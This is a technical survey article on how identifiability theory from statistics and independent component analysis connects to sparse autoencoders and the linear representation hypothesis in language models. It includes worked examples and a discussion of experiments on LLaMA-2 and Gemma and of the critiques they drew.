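# Identifiability theory, sparse autoencoders and linear representations in language models: the connecting work of 2023 to 2025

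## What is identifiability, and why does it matter for reading a neural network?

A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data from it would determine its parameters uniquely, or at least up to a harmless change such as reordering. Statisticians faced the question of identifiability decades ago in factor analysis, which explains measurements by latent variables (unobserved quantities assumed to have generated the data). The same question arises whenever someone wants to interpret a quantity that nobody can measure directly.

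A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. To do so, it turns the text into activations, which are vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent. They may report, for example, that one direction in the vector space corresponds to the language of the text. Any such report is open to two doubts. A second network with exactly the same predictions might have no such direction, and a second analysis of the same activations might find quite different directions that explain them equally well. Both doubts concern identifiability, and between 2023 and 2025 a group of papers began to address them with theorems that statisticians had developed for latent variables.

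### The definition, and two things it can mean

Write $P_\theta$ for the distribution over observations that a model produces with parameters $\theta$. In the standard definition, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, the model is identifiable if

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2 .$$

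Their example is a coin whose only parameter is the probability of heads, which we can estimate as precisely as we like with enough tosses. Now suppose a computer program simulates the tosses by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and printing "heads" if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. The settings (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the same probability, as do infinitely many others. More data or a better estimation method can't distinguish them, because the model itself makes them equivalent.

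Neural networks do not satisfy the literal definition. As Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters without changing the function. A weaker definition is more useful. It requires any two parameter settings that produce the same data distribution to be the same up to a stated, simple transformation. Models or explanations that we cannot distinguish with the available evidence form an equivalence class. For the simulated coin, each class is the set of all pairs with the same ratio. An identifiability theorem is more useful when its classes are smaller. If only the order of the coordinates is undetermined, a researcher can still pick out a single coordinate and ask what it means. If the representation is determined only up to an arbitrary invertible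 linear map, single coordinates mean nothing, though some relations between vectors may survive.

The word "identifiability" also covers two guarantees, which Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Run-to-run identifiability, which they call "statistical", means that independent trainings on the same data give the same representation, up to trivial changes. In their formal definition, any two parameter settings that minimise the training loss must yield representation functions $f$ and $f'$ with $\|f - h\circ f'\| \le \epsilon$ for some $h$ in a permitted group of transformations, such as the rotations; identifiability is exact when $\epsilon = 0$. Ground-truth identifiability, which they call "structural", means that the learned representation matches the variables that generated the data, again up to trivial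 changes. The labels can be confusing, because Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, use "statistical identifiability" for the recovery of the true latent factors.

Ground-truth identifiability implies run-to-run identifiability, since two representations that both match the truth must match each other. The converse is false. Principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions on every run as long as the variances differ, but Moran and Aragam remark that its factors often have no clear interpretation. Stability across training runs is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the real causes of its data. Even a true latent variable may not correspond to a concept, meaning a property a person can name, such as gender.

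### Two sources, mixed

The standard example of a positive identifiability result is independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers statistically independent sources from observed mixtures of them. In the linear version, the data are $x = As$, where $s$ holds the sources and $A$ is an unknown mixing matrix. Neuroscientists use ICA to separate sources of activity in brain recordings.

Take two sources. Suppose first that both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

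$$p(s_1,s_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the data is a round cloud. Rotate the sources by 45 degrees, so that $x_1=(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $x_2=(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$, and the cloud is exactly as round as before. Every rotation gives the same data distribution, so the data contain no trace of which rotation nature applied.

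Now suppose the sources are sparse, with each one zero 90% of the time and otherwise taking a positive or negative value from a continuous range. About 81% of the points sit at the origin, 18% lie on one of the two axes because a single source is active, and 1% lie elsewhere, so the plot looks like a cross. The same 45-degree rotation visibly turns the cross onto its diagonals. It also makes the coordinates dependent, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now nonzero together 19% of the time, whereas independent variables that are each nonzero 19% of the time would both be nonzero only 3.6% of the time. The correlation between them is still zero, so covariances alone are not enough to detect the rotation. The arms of the cross give the columns of $A$, except for their order, sign and length.

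Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the general fact for smooth densities. After a standard rescaling of the data, we can assume that the remaining mixing matrix $U$ is orthogonal. If the mixed variables $x=Us$ are themselves independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one-variable functions, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal everywhere. That matrix equals $U D(s) U^\top$, where $D(s)$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $(\log p_i)''(s_i)$ and $p_i$ is the density of source $i$. For standard Gaussian sources, these entries are all the same constant, so the matrix is diagonal for any $U$. For non-Gaussian sources, the entries vary, so we can choose a point where they are all different. At that point, the matrix is diagonal only if $U$ does nothing more than reorder the coordinates and flip signs. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives the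 usual, slightly less strict condition that at most one source may be Gaussian.

The linear theory is now well developed. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that the sources remain identifiable up to shift, order, scale and sign even when Gaussian noise of any covariance is added to the mixture. The result holds when the columns of $A$ are linearly independent and no source contains a Gaussian part that could be split off.

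### Why nonlinear mixtures are harder

Few real data sets are linear mixtures. Images and texts are not, and one would like to write $x=f(s)$ for an arbitrary smooth, invertible $f$. Here identifiability collapses, and the reason is a construction that Darmois published in 1952. From two observed variables define

$$z = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

Whatever the value of $x_1$, the new variable $z$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $x_1$. The pair $(x_1,z)$ therefore meets every requirement for a pair of independent components, even if $x_1$ is a mixture of the true sources. The same method can construct an independent partner for almost any smooth function of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because each variable can then be stretched to match the distribution of a true source. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) concluded in *Nonlinear independent component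 analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the mixing function is restricted.

Machine learning researchers faced the same problem two decades later, when they tried to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation, such as an object's shape or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any independent latent variables $z$ with a density, in two or more dimensions, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of $z$ unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. Two generative models related by such a map produce the same distribution of data, so a representation learned from the data alone cannot be disentangled with respect to both.

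That theorem covers arbitrary models, but a particular method might still succeed by exploiting structure in real data. So they also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The methods' biases were not enough to produce well-disentangled models reliably. The random seed and the strength of regularisation mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without the true labels.

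The way out is extra information. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) starts from an additional observed variable, for instance the time segment or the experimental subject from which a data point came. The sources are independent given this variable, and their distributions change with it. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch why this works. Let $g$ be the inverse of $f$ with Jacobian matrix $J_g$, and let the log-density of source $i$ in segment $\tau$ be $b_i(s_i)+\lambda_{\tau,i}\,q_i(s_i)$, where only the number $\lambda_{\tau,i}$ changes between segments. The log-density of the data in segment $\tau$ is then

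$$\log p_\tau(x)=\sum_i \big[b_i(g_i(x))+\lambda_{\tau,i}\,q_i(g_i(x))\big]+\log|\det J_g(x)| .$$

Subtracting the same expression for a reference segment cancels the $b_i$ and the determinant, which carries the awkward part of the nonlinearity, because they are the same in both segments. This leaves a weighted sum of the functions $q_i(s_i)$. Any other model of the same data must give the same sums in every segment, so if there are more segments than sources, and the segments vary enough, its functions are a linear transformation of the true ones. The remaining problem is linear, and ordinary ICA can solve it if the sources are also independent overall. In this version, one recovers $q_i(s_i)$ rather than $s_i$, which in the simplest models means recovering only the square of each source.

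Causal representation learning extends this idea to latent variables that can influence one another. It studies when causally meaningful latent variables can be recovered from data, often gathered under several conditions. These conditions may be interventions, such as experiments that each disable one gene. Moran and Aragam cite a proof by Squires and colleagues that, even with linear mixing, the causal graph cannot in general be recovered without at least one intervention on every latent variable.

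### More properties than dimensions

The ICA examples above had as many observed variables as sources, but a language model probably has to track far more properties of a text than its vectors have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network can do this. They worked from what is now called the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts correspond to directions, or low-dimensional subspaces, in a model's vector space. At most $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space can be exactly orthogonal, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with $d$. Superposition means packing more features into a vector space than it has dimensions, where a "feature" is, for now, any property of the input that the network represents.

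Their toy network compresses a list of feature values $v$ into a shorter vector and then tries to restore it, in the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) roughly as

$$x = Wv, \qquad v' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features an orthogonal direction each and dropped the rest, so long as all the features were usually active. When each was absent 80% of the time, four fitted in as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% all five appeared, arranged as a regular pentagon. The geometry shows the price. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so one active feature looks like a faint activation of its two neighbours. The other two have a cosine of −0.81, which the ReLU removes. Such interference does little harm if features are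 rarely active together, and this is why superposition needs sparsity.

To read such a representation, one has to undo the packing. The general method is dictionary learning, which finds a set of vectors such that each data point is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. This is written $x \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the atoms and the sparse list of weights $z$ is the code. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that this differs from ICA only in having noise and more components than observed variables, and they say people have forgotten the connection. Because there are more components than variables, $D$ has no inverse, so even a researcher who knew the right dictionary would still have to work out each code. Whether sparsity singles out one dictionary depends on uniqueness theorems, which have their own conditions.

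A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary and computes each code in one forward pass. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic form. For an activation vector $x$ of dimension $d$ and a dictionary of $n$ atoms,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}},$$

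and training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder, whose columns are the atoms. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the total size of the code, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. As in ICA, the scale is ambiguous. Doubling every atom and halving every weight in the code leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the usual remedy, holding every atom at length one. In the SAE literature, a feature is an atom together with its activation, whether or not it matches a concept.

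The penalty has a side effect, since it pulls all activations towards zero, including the correct ones. Gao and colleagues therefore dropped it and fixed the number of active features directly:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. They trained such an SAE with 16 million features on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. The design has lasted: *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still takes TopK as its standard, with four times as many features as dimensions and $k=64$.

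Neither loss refers to the true latent variables. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by covering the space densely with atoms, though its dictionary would have no structure. Good reconstruction at high sparsity is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that an SAE has found the right features.

### What next-token predictions leave open

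The last step of a language model allows a cleaner analysis. The network computes a vector $f(x)$ for the context $x$, its embedding, and stores a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$, its unembedding. The dot product of the two is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)} .$$

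Roeder and colleagues list GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models of this form. Now take any invertible matrix $M$, multiply every embedding by $M$, and multiply every unembedding by the inverse transpose $M^{-\top}$. Each logit becomes

$$(Mf(x))^\top (M^{-\top}g(y)) = f(x)^\top M^\top M^{-\top} g(y) = f(x)^\top g(y).$$

All the logits stay the same, and so do the probabilities in every context. Elhage and colleagues had made the same observation about word embeddings and the weights that read them. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, describe it as an unavoidable ambiguity in the definition of a concept.

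Suppose two contexts have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal and so have cosine 0. Multiplying both by $M=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ doubles the first coordinate, giving (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 3 and each has length $\sqrt5$, so their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. Applying $M^{-\top}=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,1)$ to an unembedding (3, 1) gives (1.5, 1), and its logits for the two contexts remain 4 and 2. A researcher studying the first network would call the two contexts unrelated, and one studying the second would call them similar, though no experiment on the networks' predictions could favour either description.

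Cosine similarity is among the most common measures in interpretability work, so this result is troubling. Angles may still be meaningful in a particular trained network, because the optimiser or the architecture may make some members of the equivalence class more likely than others. But an argument from angles has to depend on such a bias, or on a reasoned choice of geometry like the "causal inner product" that Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2023. However, Roeder and colleagues proved that, if the unembeddings are varied enough, the embeddings of two models with identical predictions differ by at most an invertible linear map.

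### Two communities, 2023 to 2025

The papers that connected these subjects came from two research communities, which Rajendran and colleagues describe. Researchers in causal representation learning, which grew out of ICA, try to build models that are interpretable from the start, and they seek proof that the latent variables can be recovered. The other community runs experiments on networks that already perform well. The two had long shared some tools, but the second community did not adopt the identifiability theorems along with them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of ICA on word vectors to work by Honkela and colleagues in 2003. It also cites a 2015 test by Faruqui and colleagues in which people had to spot the odd word out in a group. They were right 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71% of the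 time when they came from sparse codes.

In 2023 Geiger and colleagues presented causal abstraction as a theory for interpretability. A simple high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the model correctly predict the effects of matching interventions on the network. Late that year, Park, Choe and Veitch formally defined the linear representation hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a small language model. In 2024 Rajendran and colleagues proved identifiability for chosen concepts rather than all latent variables, Jiang and colleagues offered an explanation of why linear representations arise, and O'Neill and colleagues examined what an SAE's encoder cannot compute.

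Most of the direct tests followed in 2025. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, and Song and colleagues argued that agreement between such runs should become a quality standard. Klindt and colleagues combined identifiability theory, sparse coding and interpretability measures into one programme. Nelson and colleagues recount theoretical work in which Marconato and colleagues extended the 2020 linear result to models whose vectors have different dimensions, and Nielsen and colleagues asked what part of that result still holds when two models agree only approximately.

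## What does it mean for a language model to represent a concept linearly?

The idea that a concept is a direction comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" was close to the difference between those for "woman" and "man", as if one fixed vector stood for gender. Researchers later reported similar regularities inside language models, but they meant several things by "linear". Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) distinguish three senses in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the subspace sense, the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen" all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe (a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates) predicts whether the concept is present. In the intervention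 sense, adding a fixed "steering vector" to the activation changes the concept without changing others. A concept that is linear in one sense may not be linear in the others, and even when all three senses hold, they may not give the same vector.

### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a binary latent variable that depends on the context and affects the next word. They specify it by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen") for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). The English–French and English–Russian contrasts are not separable, since a word cannot be French and Russian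 at once.

As before, $f(x)$ is the embedding of a context and $g(y)$ the unembedding of a token. A concept $W$ has a direction $u_W$ if, for every counterfactual pair, the difference of the two unembeddings is a positive multiple of $u_W$. The link to measurement takes one line. The denominators of the softmax cancel when we compare two words, so

$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = f(x)^\top\big(g(\text{queen})-g(\text{king})\big)=\alpha\, f(x)^\top u_W ,\qquad \alpha>0 .$$

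The direction found from word pairs, $u_W$, therefore gives the weights of a linear probe on the embedding. A probe trained on ordinary text may have different weights. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained gender probe could partly detect French, whereas $u_W$ would not.

Steering requires a second vector, $s_W$, in the embedding space. Park and colleagues define it using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Switching from one context to the other changes the probability of the concept $W$ but not of any concept separable from it. They prove that $s_W^\top u_W>0$ and that $s_W^\top u_Z=0$ for every separable concept $Z$. In this example, adding $s_W$ to an embedding therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting the odds of "roi" over "king".

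A small example shows why the two vectors differ. Suppose the unembeddings are king = (0, 0), queen = (2, 0), roi = (1, 1) and reine = (3, 1). Both gender pairs differ by (2, 0), and both language pairs differ by (1, 1). The vector (2, −2) has a positive dot product with the gender difference and a zero dot product with the language difference, so it can steer gender. Adding it to any embedding raises the logits of "queen" and "reine" by 4 and leaves the other two unchanged. Adding the gender difference (2, 0) instead would raise "queen" by 4, "roi" by 2 and "reine" by 6, which also pushes the output towards French.

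Both theorems start from the assumption that the directions exist. Whether a given model has them is a matter for experiment.

### A replacement for ordinary cosine similarity

In the example, the gender and language directions have a cosine of 0.71. An invertible matrix can change this number without changing any prediction, so Park and colleagues conclude that choosing an inner product requires a further principle. They require causally separable concepts to be orthogonal, and call an inner product with this property a causal inner product.

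A causal inner product has the form $\langle a,b\rangle = a^\top K b$, where $K$ is a symmetric positive definite matrix and $u_W^\top K u_Z=0$ for every pair of separable concepts $W$ and $Z$. The vector $K u_W$ therefore has a positive dot product with the probe $u_W$ and a zero dot product with every $u_Z$, just as the steering vector $s_W$ does. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, $K u_W$ must equal $s_W$ up to length, so multiplying a probe by $K$ gives the direction of the steering vector for the same concept.

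One could in principle find $K$ from the directions of thousands of concepts, but nobody has that many good estimates. Park and colleagues instead assume that if we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. The assumption implies $s_W^\top\Sigma s_Z=0$. Now put $d$ mutually separable concept directions, each scaled to length one under $K$, into the columns of a matrix $C$. The two conditions become

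$$C^\top K C = I,\qquad C^\top K\,\Sigma\, K C=\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is some diagonal matrix. The first gives $C^\top K=C^{-1}$, and substituting this into the second gives $\Sigma=C\Delta C^\top$. If $\Delta$ is the identity, then $\Sigma=CC^\top=K^{-1}$, and the inner product is

$$\langle a,b\rangle_{\text{causal}} = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b .$$

Equivalently, one can "whiten" the unembeddings, stretching the space until their covariance is the identity, and then use ordinary cosines. For the four words above,

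$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gender and language directions are now orthogonal, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the gender difference (2, 0) into (2, −2), the steering vector found earlier.

This inner product removes the ambiguity. If a matrix $A$ multiplies every unembedding, then $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, the two changes cancel, and every causal cosine stays the same. The changes would also cancel if the covariance weighted words by their frequency in text, but the angles would be different. The reasons for choosing this formula are the assumption that words are drawn uniformly and the decision to set $\Delta$ to the identity. That decision fixes $d$ free numbers, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them.

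### What the experiments on LLaMA-2 found

They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, which has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, comparatives, gender, capital letters, countries and their capitals, and four pairs of languages. Most came from a standard collection of word analogies. The number of usable word pairs ranged from 4 (pronoun to possessive) to 63 (singular to plural), with 11 for gender. Only single-token words qualified, which excluded "princess". Some tokens also occur inside unrelated words, as the French word "est" does in "estuary".

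For each concept, they left out one word pair at a time, averaged the differences of the remaining pairs to estimate the direction, and checked whether the omitted pair pointed the same way. The omitted pair's projection onto that direction was usually much larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The one clear failure was the relation between a thing and its part, as in ("bus", "seats"), perhaps because no single change turns both a bus into its seats and a different object into one of its parts.

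Most pairs of concepts were close to orthogonal under the causal inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense, since verb forms resembled other verb forms and language pairs resembled other language pairs. Oddly, ordinary cosines gave broadly similar results in LLaMA-2, though they made the contrast between common and rare words overlap with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, ordinary cosines did not reflect meaning, but the causal inner product still did.

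To test measurement, they took random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French–Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, separated the two sets of embeddings, but the gender direction did not. For steering, they collected 15 contexts in which "king" was the most likely next word. After "Long live the", a large enough step along the gender vector made "queen" the most likely word. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman", with "queen" second.

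In the steering test, adding a vector $s$ to the final embedding changes the log-odds of two words by $s^\top(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$, whatever the context. Repeating the test in 15 contexts therefore measures the same property of the unembeddings 15 times. The Wikipedia test adds more evidence, because it depends on the embeddings the network computes for real text.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. No word is just like "dog" except for not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts by strengthening the requirement on steering. A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different animal words.

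Let $\ell$ be the animal vector in the whitened space, where embeddings and unembeddings share one geometry. Steering by $\ell$ changes the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by $\ell^\top(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{cat}))$. This change must be zero because steering toward "animal" should not favor one animal over another, so every animal word has the same dot product with $\ell$. By the same argument, all non-animal words share another value, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. The gap between the two values gives the concept a natural length as well as a direction, so we can treat concepts as vectors and add and subtract them. The category {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} is then a polytope, the solid shape whose corners are its four vectors.

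Hierarchy turns into orthogonality. The difference $\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$ separates mammals from other animals, and steering towards "animal" must not affect that distinction, so

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp \ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}} .$$

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal part, and the vector for "bird" adds a different orthogonal part. Park and colleagues infer that separate sparse autoencoder features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would point in similar directions and be hard to disentangle, whereas the differences between these vectors would be cleanly separated.

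They tested this on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of synonym sets. They kept the sets with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which gave 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words, using a method that separates those words from the rest of the vocabulary while keeping their projections close together. The theory predicts 1 for words with the property and 0 for others, on a normalized scale. The held-out 30% of words landed near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words fell to about 0. Results for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

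Steering from "plant" to "animal" shifted the log-odds of plant–animal word pairs by 5.13 on average and those of mammal–reptile pairs by −0.06. The theory predicts no change for any mammal–reptile pair. The average fits that prediction, but the shifts had a standard deviation of 1.22, and a shift of that size multiplies the odds by more than three.

### Would random concepts look the same?

Whitening pushes vectors apart, and in a space with thousands of dimensions most vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected to both papers on these grounds. They reran the code for the hierarchy experiments with categories of emotions and with nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The plots looked much like the originals, as did plots from an untrained model with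 random unembeddings.

Their argument is simplest when the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. Whitening can then make all the tokens exactly orthogonal, and every consistent hierarchy, however arbitrary, satisfies the theorem. For example, the made-up concept {dog, sandwich, running} could have a parent concept that adds {France, scientist, diamond}. If the six words are orthogonal vectors of length one, and each concept is the average of its words, then the product of child and parent is $3\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac16$. The squared length of the parent is also $6\cdot\tfrac1{36}=\tfrac16$, so the parent is orthogonal to the difference between them. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B are still nearly orthogonal, with cosines of only about $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx 0.02$.

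In a reply to an earlier version of the post, Park conceded that the first experiments lacked baselines, and pointed out that the emotion plot had never used a vector for joy. When he computed one from the critics' own word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the value expected by chance. The hierarchical theory predicts some similarity because both are emotions, whereas the critics had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. A reader of the post also noticed that the words of each random category helped to define both axes of the nonsense plots, so those plots could hardly have looked different. The original animal plot has the same weakness.

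The revised hierarchy paper includes two controls. The first replaces the true parent with a random concept and finds cosines far from zero. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) explain why this shows little in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. If a child vector $c$ and a random vector $r$ are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between $c-r$ and $r$ is −0.71, because subtracting $r$ gives $c-r$ a component in the direction of $-r$.

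The second control is better. Park and colleagues estimated each concept from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The shuffled model's vectors were then no longer orthogonal, with cosines around −0.2, while the real model's still were. For random orthogonal words and a child half the size of its parent, the averages used above give about −0.24, so an effect of this size is expected. The real model's vectors stay orthogonal because its estimates barely depend on which words are sampled. This is evidence that the concept vectors are stable, but the held-out words had already provided such evidence. Orthogonality adds little, since it follows almost automatically once all animal words have similar projections.

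The objection therefore undermines only some of the evidence. The polytopes show very little, because three or four vectors in general position always form a triangle or a tetrahedron. Chance would also produce the many near-zero cosines between the 27 concepts. The similarity among verb forms is partly built in, because several verb concepts share their base words, and if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are orthogonal and equally long, then $b-a$ and $c-a$ have a cosine of 0.5. But random vectors would not make an omitted word pair align with the others, put unseen animal words near 1, or separate French from Spanish passages. Nor would they make sibling concepts similar, and that similarity disappeared in the shuffled model. The remaining evidence is good support for the existence of many concept directions in the last layer, but not for the claim that orthogonality in the whitened space shows which concepts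 are separable.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reaches a compatible view by a different method. In both word vectors and language models, the first principal components separate broad WordNet subtrees, and later components separate progressively finer ones. This pattern does not require concepts to be exactly orthogonal.

### Concepts that no single word expresses

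Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, illustrate the limits of word pairs with the statement "The earth is flat", which is false even though no single token makes it false. They add that a pair can be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" are also neighbouring playing cards.

Their alternative starts from pairs of prompts, one with the property and one without. They subtract the two activations, optionally whiten the difference, and scale it to length one, giving unit vectors $d_1,\dots,d_k$. They model these as draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions, with density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\mu^\top d)$. The log-likelihood depends on the mean direction $\mu$ only through $\kappa\,\mu^\top\sum_i d_i$, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of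 $\mu$ points along the sum of the $d_i$. The concept vector therefore weights every pair equally, however large the difference between its activations. Nguyen and Leng report that their method monitors and steers LLaMA models better than earlier methods.

The method works at any layer and for any concept that prompts can express, but it gives up part of what made the original theory testable. Nguyen and Leng define a binary concept as a unit vector, so they assume that a direction exists, and their definition doesn't require steering to leave other concepts unchanged. For example, if the truthful prompts also happen to be longer, the vector will partly reflect length. They also leave the choice of geometry open, trying both the plain and the whitened version.

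*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) similarly extends the work on hierarchies. It studies middle layers and names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as an instance of a baseball player, which the WordNet experiments could not include.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak version, a distinction Lee and colleagues take from a 2024 analysis by Smith. In the strong version, networks represent all the features they use as directions, while in the weak version they represent some features this way.

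There is good evidence against the strong version. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. The best-known examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in circles. A single direction cannot represent these cycles, because the last day or month has to be next to the first. Lee and colleagues list other shapes. Several models place the numbers they use in two-digit addition on a spiral. A small recurrent network (an older kind of model that reads a sequence one step at a time) stores tokens in concentric layers, with distance from the centre encoding each token's position.

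The circle formed by the days of the week contradicts the definition of linear representation in which every feature is one direction, but not the broader one in which features occupy low-dimensional subspaces, because a circle lies in a plane and a plane is a linear subspace. A linear classifier with seven outputs can even identify each day perfectly, since every point on a circle is the furthest one in some direction. The concentric layers are a more serious exception, because distance from a centre is not a linear function of position in any subspace.

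By contrast, one good example confirms the weak version, and no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. They argue that a claim about linearity is testable only if it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. A feature is then linearly represented if some linear map from the activations predicts it on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance.

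Whether a representation looks linear can depend on which feature researchers test for, as it did in a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black from white discs only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence of a non-linear representation. When Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, accuracy reached 99%. Colour depends on a combination of ownership and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot in general detect such a combination even if both parts are represented linearly. Results can also depend on the dataset. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the problems in one collection of word analogies but under 30% in a larger one.

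Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a linear representation forms from whether the network uses it. A successful probe shows that a linear map can extract the information, but only an intervention can show that the rest of the network relies on it. The theorems about word pairs concern the step from the last layer to the output, so they cannot justify a probe or a sparse autoencoder in the middle of a network, although many papers cite them for that purpose.

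### Which differences between representations count?

Researchers can test a claim about one model, layer, feature and dataset, but they usually want it to describe more than one set of weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers must then decide which representations to treat as the same. Different decisions give different hypotheses, so in their view the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims rather than a single claim.

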